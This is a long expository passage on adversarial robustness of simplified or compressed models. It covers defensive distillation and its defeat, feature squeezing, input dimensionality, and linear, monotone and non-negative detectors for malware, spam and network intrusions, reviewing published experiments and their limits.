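Defensive distillation is the best-known case of a compression method that failed as a defense. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted ordinary distillation to make a network smoother rather than smaller, keeping the second network the same size as the first.

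The method depends on temperature, a number T in the formula that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. With two classes and scores of 10 and 5, the first class has a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 and 62.2% at T = 10. Defensive distillation works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
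2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that alters a few pixels heavily to make the network choose a particular wrong class. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped FGSM.

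That month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. A network trained at a high temperature, T, learns much larger raw scores because the formula divides them by T. If T is 50 and the scores of the top two classes differ by 5 after this division, the raw scores differ by 250. Once the temperature returns to 1, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

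The fix was to shrink the scores before computing the gradient, as Croce and Hein later did with another model. With this and two other small changes, the attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as the chosen wrong digit, while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784. The distilled network was no more resistant than an ordinary one.

A second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also by Carlini and Wagner, introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. It also showed that an attacker can break the defense without using the distilled network's gradients. The attacker computes altered images that an ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence, and these fool the distilled network too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could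 evade the original method and proposed a revised version.

The method had multiplied the raw scores without making them less sensitive relative to the margins between them. Multiplying every score by 50 makes both the margin and the shift that an attacker can cause 50 times larger. The failure means that small gradients in a distilled network are not evidence of robustness on their own, but it doesn't show that ordinary distillation into a smaller network is harmful.

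### What average accuracy can hide

Compression can also cause errors without any attacker, and average test accuracy may not reveal them, especially when they affect rare cases. Suppose a test set of 10,000 scans includes 50 with an uncommon tumour. The original network finds 45 of these and the pruned one finds 25. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but the detection rate for that tumour drops from 90% to 50%.

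Pruning methods are usually designed to keep the total loss over the training data low, so they can remove a weight that matters for only a few images and cause errors on those images. A hospital should therefore compare the original and pruned networks on each diagnosis and patient group separately, with enough rare cases to detect a change.

Natural corruptions, such as fog, blur or camera noise, are another risk. Da Silva and colleagues tested quantization, pruning and clustering on three common networks, alone and in combination, using 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each type, they divided the compressed network's errors by the original's. They then averaged these ratios and expressed the result as a percentage, so a score of 100 means no change. On CIFAR-10, 31 of 45 compressed networks scored 100 or less.

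The other results varied widely. One 8-bit ResNet-50 that was also pruned and clustered scored 76.7. Another, with quantization-aware training alone, scored 201.7, so it made about twice as many errors as the original. The difference was partly visible in clean accuracy, which rose from 88% to 92.67% in the first network and fell to 62.89% in the second. The first network's improvement may be due more to the extra training that accompanied compression than to the compression itself, since the original network did not receive that training.

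Hardware faults can damage a network's weights after deployment. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated faults that fix random weights at zero in a small network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. They attacked the network with PGD at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average accuracy under attack over five runs, in percent, ± standard deviation.

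| Weights pruned | No faults | Faults in 40% of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17 ± 0.92 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 92.25 ± 1.52 | 71.07 ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 91.26 ± 1.27 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 92.32 ± 1.27 | 78.95 ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 89.59 ± 1.28 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

Pruning did not clearly make the network more fragile, and the moderately pruned versions did best. But results varied so much between runs that this ranking may be due to chance. The comparison also favours pruned networks, because the same percentage of faults hits fewer weights in them. With faults in 80% of the remaining weights, every version fell to roughly the level of guessing, although pruning 80% of the weights had done little harm. Unlike random faults, pruning removes the smallest weights and lets the rest adjust through retraining.

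Dangarikar and Merkel also found that adversarial training made the network less tolerant of faults. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of an ordinarily trained network, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed. Recognizing digits is an easy task and the simulation covered only weights stuck at zero, so a developer of a safety-critical device would need to repeat the test with the faults its own hardware produces.

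## Fewer input features, coarser inputs and fewer output classes

Engineers can also simplify the task and leave the network as it is. They can give a model fewer input features, round or blur its inputs, or have it choose between fewer classes. Each change removes something an attacker could exploit, but it may also remove information the model needs to classify correctly.

### How vulnerability grows with the number of inputs

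In the linear example, small changes to every input added up, so each extra input let the attacker shift the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the total shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average size of the weights stays the same.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Engineers usually start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, so that its output stays about the same size. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d, and the largest shift is about ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d. At ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.1 for a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of about 0.1, and 1 for a neuron with 10,000 inputs and weights of about 0.01. A hundred times as many inputs therefore makes the shift ten times as large, while the neuron's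 usual output stays about the same size.

The team proved that the same growth occurs in deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. The proof assumes that:

- each ReLU unit outputs zero half the time, whatever the weights are;
- the neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice;
- each weight has an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron;
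- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- every input reaches the output through the same pattern of layer sizes (the l2 result does not need this condition).

These conditions hold for a network before training, but training breaks them. Residual networks do not meet them even before training. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so it applies only to small changes in the input.

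Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The largest images held 64 times as many numbers but no new information, and every network had the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was the same at all sizes, but gradients still grew with √d and made the networks more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The test attacks were very small, at 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a grey level.

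In a further test with about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, the team found that adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original 256-pixel images than on reduced copies. Pixels that add information can be worth keeping if training controls the network's sensitivity, so the case for removing inputs is strongest when the inputs are redundant.

The number of inputs also differs from the number an attacker can change. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the full image and restricts the attack to a fixed subspace, a limited set of directions in which the image may change. The distinction matters in network security, where an attacker controls only some features of the traffic.

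### Depth in network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system raises an alert when traffic looks malicious. Its inputs are usually summary features of each connection, such as duration and packet counts, so it has far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained five networks with one to five hidden layers on 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of traffic from simulated company networks. They standardized the features, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, and attacked the networks with FGSM. The table gives recall, the percentage of malicious connections that each network detected.

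| Hidden layers | No attack | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 88.5 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 43.1 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 53.9 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 0.1, the deepest network missed every malicious connection. Its overall accuracy was still 80%, because about four fifths of the test traffic was harmless.

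The same designs showed no such pattern on handwritten digits. At the same budget, accuracy was 35.3% with one hidden layer, 50.1% with four and 45.1% with five. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that 784 inputs make even a shallow network vulnerable, so depth adds little, and that a shallow network has a natural advantage when there are few inputs. But the digit networks were poor classifiers. Their clean accuracy was 87% to 91%, while the small network of Szegedy and colleagues reached over 98% on the same kind of image.

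The experiment also did not isolate the effect of depth. The two deepest networks included a layer of 512 units, while the one-layer network had 64 units. The deepest traffic detector had about 152,000 weights and the shallowest about 5,000, so the difference could come from size as much as depth.

### The "no-defense defense"

A larger follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, draft of May 2026), reports about 2,200 experiments on a corrected version of the same dataset. The experiments varied the number of hidden layers from one to five and the number of features from 12 to 123. They also compared ReLU with two smoother activation functions, Tanh and ELU, and tested dropout, which switches off random units during training. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point.

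To choose features, they ranked all 123 by how well each one separated the classes. The top 12 accounted for about 95% of the total importance. The clean F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alerts that are correct), were:

| Hidden layers | 12 features | 30 features | 123 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9604 | 0.9950 | 0.9966 |
| 2 | 0.9714 | 0.9960 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.9778 | 0.9993 | 0.9977 |
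| 4 | 0.9780 | 0.9990 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9780 | 0.9998 | 0.9980 |

Attack success rates rose with depth for all three attacks. They generally rose with the number of features too, but at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 the 12-feature models were easier to attack than the 30-feature ones. The draft's explanation is that with so few features, all of them are important, so any successful change alters something the decision depends on. ReLU networks had much lower attack success rates than Tanh or ELU networks, and dropout made little difference.

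Based on these results, elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a model with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, with no other defense. They compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and used every feature. At an attack budget of 0.5 (half a standard deviation), the attack success rate stayed below 0.3 against the simple model. It exceeded 0.5 and 0.6 against the deep ReLU networks and approached 1 against the deep networks with Tanh or ELU.

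The one-layer model also trained faster, taking about 8 seconds compared with 31 seconds for the five-layer model on the same features. Its performance on clean inputs is close to that of the deeper models, but small differences in F1 can matter to the people who handle alerts. With 30 features, about 9 in every 1,000 alerts from the one-layer model were false, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 from the five-layer model. Cutting the features from 30 to 12 hurt performance more, raising the share of malicious connections that the one-layer model missed from 0.09% to 5.35%.

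### Does simplicity explain the result?

The comparison with adversarial training changes three things at once, because the simple model is shallower, has a quarter of the features and receives ordinary training. An l∞ attacker can also change four times as many inputs in the models it is compared with. The draft does not compare the simple model with an adversarially trained version of itself, and anyone deciding whether to skip adversarial training would need that comparison. When Rodriguez and colleagues adversarially trained small and large medical networks, even the smallest became much more robust.

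Another concern is gradient masking, which the draft gives as the reason for ReLU's advantage. A ReLU unit has a slope of zero whenever its input is negative, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that this stops the attack from finding good directions. If they are right, an attack that needs no gradients could still fool the model. Their explanation may be incomplete, since ResNets also use ReLU units and PGD reduced their accuracy on X-rays to almost nothing. One warning sign of masking is also absent, because PGD and BIM generally did better than FGSM. But all three attacks follow the same gradient, so this is weak evidence against masking.

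The headline figures are also averages across attacks, and including a weak attack such as FGSM makes every model look safer. A real attacker needs only one method to work on a given connection, so a tester should count a connection as missed if any attack succeeds.

The attacks also changed features without checking that the result was possible traffic. For example, an attack can raise a connection's duration, number of packets and packets per second independently, although the third depends on the other two. It can also set a protocol indicator to 0.5, when real traffic either uses a protocol or does not. The 2025 study defends this approach on the grounds that any change to real traffic eventually becomes a change to the features. That would be enough if a model resisted every change within the budget, because it would then resist the realistic ones too. Neither model does, so a deep network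 that fails mainly on impossible inputs could still be the safer one in use. The draft acknowledges that its white-box attacker is unrealistic, and all its results come from one dataset.

One experiment could settle most of these questions. It would train eight detectors with the same activation function and layer width, covering every combination of:

- one or five hidden layers;
- 30 or 123 features;
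- ordinary or adversarial training.

The tester would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate and attack it with PGD, a gradient-free method such as Square Attack, and transfer attacks built on the other seven detectors. The attacks would make only changes that an intruder could produce in working traffic, and the tester would repeat the test on other datasets. If the simple model's advantage disappeared under the gradient-free attack, gradient masking would have been the cause. If adversarial training greatly improved the simple model, simplification would be a useful addition to that defense but not a substitute for it. The recommendation would hold if the simple model kept its lead and adversarial training added little.

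### Choosing features by what they cost to change

Selecting features only for accuracy can make a detector easier to evade. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter with a smaller dictionary. Its accuracy on ordinary mail may not change, but a spammer may have to disguise fewer words to get past it. The ten-weight model in the linear example had the same weakness under an l0 budget.

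Their remedy adds the attacker's difficulty to the selection rule. For a feature set θ, the score is

score = G(θ) + λ · S(θ)

G is the classifier's estimated performance without an attack, and S is the average smallest change that lets a malicious sample evade detection. The constant λ sets how much security counts. Suppose G is accuracy and λ = 0.01. A feature set with 97% accuracy that a spammer can evade by changing two words scores 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.99. A feature set with 96% accuracy that requires five changes scores higher, at 0.96 + 0.05 = 1.01.

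One version of the method works backwards from the full set:

1. Remove one feature temporarily, retrain the classifier and estimate G.
2. Simulate attacks on malicious samples to estimate S.
3. Put the feature back, and repeat for every other feature.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose absence gives the highest score.
5. Continue until the chosen number of features remains.

The method takes a lot of computation because each step requires retraining the model and simulating new attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on spam and malicious PDF files and report that it can improve security with far fewer features. The result depends on how well the simulated attack represents the real one.

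Raw l2 distances can also mislead when comparing models with different numbers of features. If an attacker moves each of 100 features by 0.1, the l2 distance is 1, but moving each of 25 features by 0.1 gives only 0.5. The larger model would look twice as hard to attack, even though each feature moved by the same amount. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) therefore normalizes the smallest successful change before comparing models. It concentrates on Lasso, which selects features during training by pushing many weights to exactly zero.

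The same calculation can account for how hard each change is to make. Counting changed features treats them all alike, but some take almost no effort to alter. A spammer can write "che@p" for "cheap" in seconds. An intruder can often add padding to packets or pause between them, but would find it harder to change features that depend on how the victim's server responds. Suppose an intruder can evade one detector by changing three features that take 1 unit of effort each, and another by changing one feature that takes 10. The first detector looks safer by number of changes, but the second takes more than three times as much effort to evade.

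Before removing any features, developers should ask people who know the attacks which ones an attacker can change easily, with difficulty or not at all. Useful features that are hard to change are the best ones to keep. If an easily changed feature adds little accuracy, developers can simply remove it, but if it adds a lot, they can keep it and limit its influence. Attackers can move some features in only one direction, which permits a different kind of constraint on the model.

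The 2026 draft ranked features by how well they separated the classes, without considering how easily an intruder could change them. Many of its 30 features could therefore be easy to change. elShehaby and Matrawy had already proposed a "perturb-ability score" for traffic features in separate work, and combining it with their tests of depth would make the recommendation more useful.

### Rounding and smoothing images

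An attacker can usually change any pixel in an image, so there is no obvious set of easy-to-change features to remove. Developers can make the pixels less precise instead. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested two main ways of doing this before an image reaches the network.

Color depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a smaller set of values. With i bits, the program multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides it by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1, so raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect. This method works well against attacks that change many pixels slightly. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. This removes an isolated white dot on a dark background, so smoothing works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

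The table gives results in percent. The attacked column averages nine to eleven attacks on 100 images that the network had first classified correctly.

| Images | Treatment | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 99.43 | 13.00 |
| | 1 bit | 99.33 | 62.70 |
| | 3-by-3 median | 98.95 | 55.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.84 | 2.27 |
| | 4 bits | 93.11 | 44.82 |
| | 2-by-2 median | 89.29 | 77.27 |
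| ImageNet | None | 69.70 | 2.78 |
| | 4 bits | 68.00 | 52.11 |
| | 2-by-2 median | 65.40 | 68.11 |

Rounding cost almost nothing on digits, which are nearly black and white already. Smoothing cost 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, and it could be a worse choice for scans in which a diagnosis depends on fine detail. (On ImageNet, the attacked figure exceeds the clean one because it excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack.)

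Xu and colleagues used both treatments together to detect attacks and did not recommend either alone. Their system compares the network's probabilities for the original image with those for each treated copy. If the original gives two classes 90% and 10% and a treated copy gives them 20% and 80%, the differences add up to 1.4 out of a possible 2. The system rejects the image if the largest total for any copy exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of legitimate images. On average, it detected 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on the photographs, but it caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10.

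The attacker in these tests did not know about the defense. Two months after the first version of the paper appeared, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the defense with full knowledge of how it worked. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so they computed gradients on the network without the rounding step. After each search step, they checked whether the rounded image also fooled the network. They also restarted the search from several random points. To attack the complete detector, they followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images together and kept only results below the detection threshold.

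The attack succeeded on every image tested, up to 100 from each dataset. The table gives the average l2 size of the changes, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Defense | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for digits, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2-by-2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing gave almost no protection, and a 5-by-5 filter made digits easier to attack, reducing the change needed to 0.612. Rounding forced the attacker to make changes about three to four times as large. On CIFAR-10, though, a person would hardly notice a change of 0.601, which is less than three grey levels per number when spread evenly over 3,072 numbers. The complete detector also required a smaller change on CIFAR-10 than rounding alone. That should not happen if both searches found the smallest possible change, so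 the figure for rounding is probably too high.

Rounding fully protected the classifier in Nakkiran's constructed task because every feature had only two possible values, far apart. In a photograph, many values lie close to a rounding threshold, and a small change moves them across it. Squeezing takes little computation, and developers can still use it to hinder attackers who do not expect it. Xu and colleagues found that it often worked well with adversarial training on digits, but again the attacker did not adapt to the rounding.

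### Asking for fewer classes

A model that chooses between fewer classes has fewer boundaries for an attacker to cross. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) tested whether having fewer classes also makes each remaining boundary harder to cross.

They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to separate one target class from the rest. One network had only two labels, the target and "other", while the rest had more detailed labels, up to the full ten. To compare the networks fairly, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed whether a network put an image in the target class. If the target was a dog, making a network mistake a cat for an aeroplane did not count. They repeated the test with 20 random orderings of the classes.

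Accuracy under attack fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing them to four or two helped considerably. With ordinary training and no attack, more detailed labels slightly improved accuracy. A developer who needs only a yes-or-no answer should therefore consider adversarially training on yes-or-no labels, instead of training on detailed labels and merging the answers later.

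When the application needs all ten classes, Qian and colleagues propose training ten networks, each recognizing one class, and choosing the class with the highest score. They call this method ROBIN. The table compares it with a single ten-class network on CIFAR-10, using the same adversarial training and 20-step PGD with an l∞ budget of 8 grey levels. Figures are in percent.

| Network design | Clean, single | Clean, ROBIN | PGD, single | PGD, ROBIN |
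|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 63.3 | 58.5 | 30.3 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 43.9 | 44.7 |

The gains under PGD were small for the ResNets. The largest PGD gain came with an l2 budget of 0.5, where the small network improved from 47.4% to 55.4%. Most gains were larger under a Carlini–Wagner attack, and with the same l2 budget the small network improved from 47.9% to 65.6%. The exception was ResNet-50 under that attack with an l∞ budget, where ROBIN did slightly worse than the single network.

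The team designed attacks for the combined model. One attacked each of the ten networks separately and counted any success, and another treated them as a single network with a smooth final step. In l2 tests on a ResNet-18 version, the first attack left 3,263 images misclassified and the second left 3,641, with 3,259 of them in common. Attacking all ten networks together therefore added little, because their gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The study did not use AutoAttack, so the remaining advantage could be smaller than it appears.

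ROBIN has about ten times as many parameters as the network it replaces, so it is not a simpler system overall. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone does not explain the gain in robustness, because ResNet-50 was about as robust as the smaller ResNet-18. Comparing ROBIN with ten ordinary ten-class networks voting together would test this better. Results depend on how engineers divide the classes. Training a network for each pair of classes greatly reduced clean accuracy, and a two-level hierarchy had poor robustness. An earlier defense by Abbasi and Gagné combined one general network with specialist networks for different subsets of classes. He and colleagues defeated it on every digit they attacked, although they had to make changes 81% larger than for a single network.

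Merging classes is more promising when the decision is simple. Qian and colleagues suggest airport screening, where a system could report that a bag contains something dangerous without naming the item. A hospital could also use a model that only decides whether a specialist should see a scan. Most malware and intrusion detectors can't benefit because they already have just two classes. Merging is also a poor choice if staff need the missing detail, for example to choose between treatments for two kinds of tumour.

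## Linear, monotone and decision-tree models

Many malware and spam detectors work on lists of named features, such as the permissions an app requests or the words in a message. Engineers can therefore use models with a simple, fixed form: a weighted sum, a score that never falls when an attacker adds content, or a tree of yes-or-no questions. These models let engineers calculate what an attacker has to do to evade the detector, and sometimes rule out one kind of attack completely. However, they are often less accurate than more complex models, and they protect only against the changes that the engineers planned for.

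### Linear detectors with evenly spread weights

Drebin is a linear model that detects malicious Android apps. Without running an app, it examines the code and the manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as permission to send text messages, and 0 otherwise. Drebin flags the app if its score is zero or more.

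An attacker who knows the weights of a linear detector can easily find the fewest feature changes needed to evade it. The attacker ranks the features by absolute weight and works down the list, removing features that raise the score and adding absent ones that lower it. Each change lowers the score by the size of one weight, so K changes lower it by at most K times the largest absolute weight.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) present Sec-SVM, a detector based on a support vector machine (SVM) that keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. After each training step, the program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one. The detector then has to spread its decision over many features, so an attacker has to change many of them.

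The team tested this on 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, using the 10,000 features that best separated the two groups. They set each detector to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake. Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the best alternative, a detector that averaged 50 ordinary SVMs and caught over 96%. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed. Sec-SVM's rate fell to 60% after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, although fifteen changes is 7.5 times as many as two. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

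The attacks on Sec-SVM were also harder to carry out because they mostly removed features, while attacks on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. Adding an unused permission or code that never runs doesn't affect the app. But to hide a suspicious system call, for example, an attacker has to encrypt the code that makes it, which can introduce other suspicious calls or stop the app from working.

No choice of weights helps against an attacker who can make enough changes. When the team simulated attackers who copied features common in harmless apps, the malicious apps eventually had almost the same features as harmless ones, so no model could have separated them well. The team also tried using only manifest features, which an attacker cannot easily remove, but this version detected much less malware even without an attack.

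### A few large changes or many small ones

Spreading the weights helps only against an attacker who changes a limited number of features. Suppose two detectors give the same malicious file a score of 5, and both flag any file that scores 2.5 or more:

- The first relies on five features that are present in the file, each with a weight of 1. Removing two of them leaves a score of 3, and removing a third leaves 2, so three changes are enough to evade it.
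- The second relies on fifty present features, each with a weight of 0.1. Removing 25 leaves exactly 2.5, which it still flags, so the attacker has to remove 26.

If the attacker can change every feature slightly, lowering each one by 0.1 takes 5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 off the first score and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 off the second. Both detectors still flag the file, with a score of 4.5. Because the weights add up to 5 in each detector, both fail once the attacker can lower every feature by more than 0.5.

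The second detector could even be the weaker one. If it also had fifty features that are absent from the file, each with a weight of −0.1, the attacker could raise those slightly while lowering the others. The absolute weights would then add up to 10, and a change of just over 0.25 per feature would be enough to evade detection. A limit on the largest weight does not limit the sum of the absolute weights.

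The right design therefore depends on the threat model. Drebin's features are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts, and evenly distributed weights are a sensible choice. If a detector uses continuous measurements, such as the length of a connection, an engineer may need to limit the sum of the weights as well.

Demontis and colleagues call this a trade-off between security and sparsity, because a sparse model, which relies on few features, is easy to describe but easier to evade. Engineers can also set different weight limits for each feature, allowing larger weights on those that are hard to change. The team used the same limits for every feature in its experiments because it is often difficult to know which features are hard to change.

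### Scores that cannot fall when an attacker adds content

A monotone detector makes some evasive changes useless. In an ordinary spam filter, "prize" might raise a message's score by 2 and "agenda" might lower it by 1.5, so a spammer can add words like "agenda" until the message gets through. If no weight can be negative, adding words can never lower the score.

Requiring non-negative weights also prevents an attacker from lowering a neural network's score by adding content, provided the inputs are non-negative and added content can only raise them. Each layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so raising an input cannot lower the sum, and a ReLU unit never turns a larger value into a smaller output. The training program sets any negative weight to zero after each update.

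Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the method on Windows malware and spam. One malware detector was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other was a linear model that checked for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew each detector completely but could only add content: an unused section at the end of a program, or extra words in an email. The results, in percent, were:

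| Detector | Version | Clean accuracy | Malware or spam missed without an attack | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Ordinary | 94.1 | 2.8 | 95.4 |
| | Non-negative | 89.4 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Byte sequences | Ordinary | 95.5 | 1.3 | 100 |
| | Non-negative | 91.1 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Spam, 2006 emails | Ordinary | 96.5 | 0.7 | 100 |
| | Non-negative | 82.6 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Spam, 2007 emails | Ordinary | 99.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
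| | Non-negative | 93.6 | 6.0 | 0 |

The ordinary linear models were easy to evade. An attacker needed 41 byte sequences to get every malicious program past the malware detector, seven words to get every spam message past the 2006 filter, and four for the 2007 filter.

The constraint also made the detectors miss much more malware and spam when nobody was attacking them. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because security vendors would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs. But the share of alerts that were correct also fell, from 91.3% to 90.8% for MalConv and from 97.4% to 91.2% for the 2006 spam filter.

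Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attackers use the method. The ordinary byte-sequence detector catches 98.7% of unaltered malware but none of the altered files, while the non-negative version catches 88.5% of both, so it catches more overall once about 10% of malicious files use the attack. For the 2006 spam filter, the threshold is about 17%.

An engineer could also run both versions. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary one until there are signs of an attack, then switching to the constrained one. Another option is to flag a file if either version does. This keeps the protection against added content without requiring anyone to recognize an attack, but it produces the false alarms of both versions.

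A second study from 2018 found a smaller loss of accuracy. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) trained a network with two hidden layers on the Drebin apps. With non-negative weights, it missed 6.29% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.75% of harmless apps, and an attack that added manifest features never succeeded. Kouzemtchenko reports no significant loss of accuracy. Even so, at those rates about 15% of alerts on the full set of 129,013 apps would be false, with about 930 false alerts and 5,200 correct ones.

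Kouzemtchenko tried penalizing negative weights without forbidding them, but the best resulting network did worse than the fully constrained one on every measure. One possible reason is that a later layer can magnify a small negative weight. A weight of −0.01 followed by one of 500 has the same effect as a single weight of −5, but the penalty on the −0.01 is tiny.

### Why appended content could still fool MalConv

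The constraint should have reduced MalConv's evasion rate to zero, but 0.6% of files still evaded detection. Fleshman and colleagues traced this to padding. MalConv pads the end of each file with a special value until the input is about 2.1 million units long. The malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter and so had more padding, and the network learned to use padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending a section to a file replaced some of the padding, which removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

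Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022), in *MAL2GCN*, identify a more general problem with non-negative MalConv, which is its embedding layer. They cite three studies, from 2019 and 2021, that found the network vulnerable to appended content, and they attribute this to the embedding layer. The layer converts each byte into eight learned numbers because byte values are codes rather than quantities, so a byte of 200 doesn't represent more of anything than a byte of 100.

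The guarantee requires that added content never lower any of the network's inputs, and the embedding layer breaks this condition. Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of eight, with padding embedded as (0.3, 0.1) and an appended byte as (0.1, 0.2). Replacing the padding with the byte lowers the first number, which can lower the malware score. Making the embedding non-negative doesn't help, since all four numbers here are already positive.

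Kargarnovin and colleagues therefore built a detector, Mal2GCN, whose inputs are counts. It represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another and counts how often each function uses certain system calls and text strings. Inserting harmless code into a function can only raise these counts. Non-negative weights reduced Mal2GCN's clean accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4% and MalConv's from 95.0% to 90.5% on the same data.

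To test the detectors, the team inserted harmless-looking code that never runs into the source code of a malicious program and recompiled it. Ordinary Mal2GCN detected 40% of the altered programs, an adversarially trained version detected 75%, and the non-negative version detected all of them. Non-negative MalConv detected only 0.08%, compared with 7.15% for ordinary MalConv. This is probably because recompiling broke up the byte sequences MalConv relied on, so the attack removed features as well as adding them.

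All 2,000 altered programs came from one piece of malware, so the perfect score may not generalize to others. The guarantee covers only code inserted into existing functions. Mal2GCN averages the results for all of a program's functions, so an attacker might lower the program's score by adding many nearly empty functions. For example, if ten functions average 0.6, adding ten with a value of zero lowers the average to 0.3.

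### Features that an attacker can only raise

A monotone model is therefore only as secure as its features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, treat this as the main design problem. Their threat model allows changes of any size, as long as they come from a permitted set of transformations that keep the program working. The paper assumes that the attacker lacks the malware's source code, which is true of many buyers of ready-made malware.

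A detector is robust under this definition if no sequence of permitted transformations can turn a program it flags into one it passes as harmless. If no permitted transformation can lower any feature, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises, the detector is robust by design.

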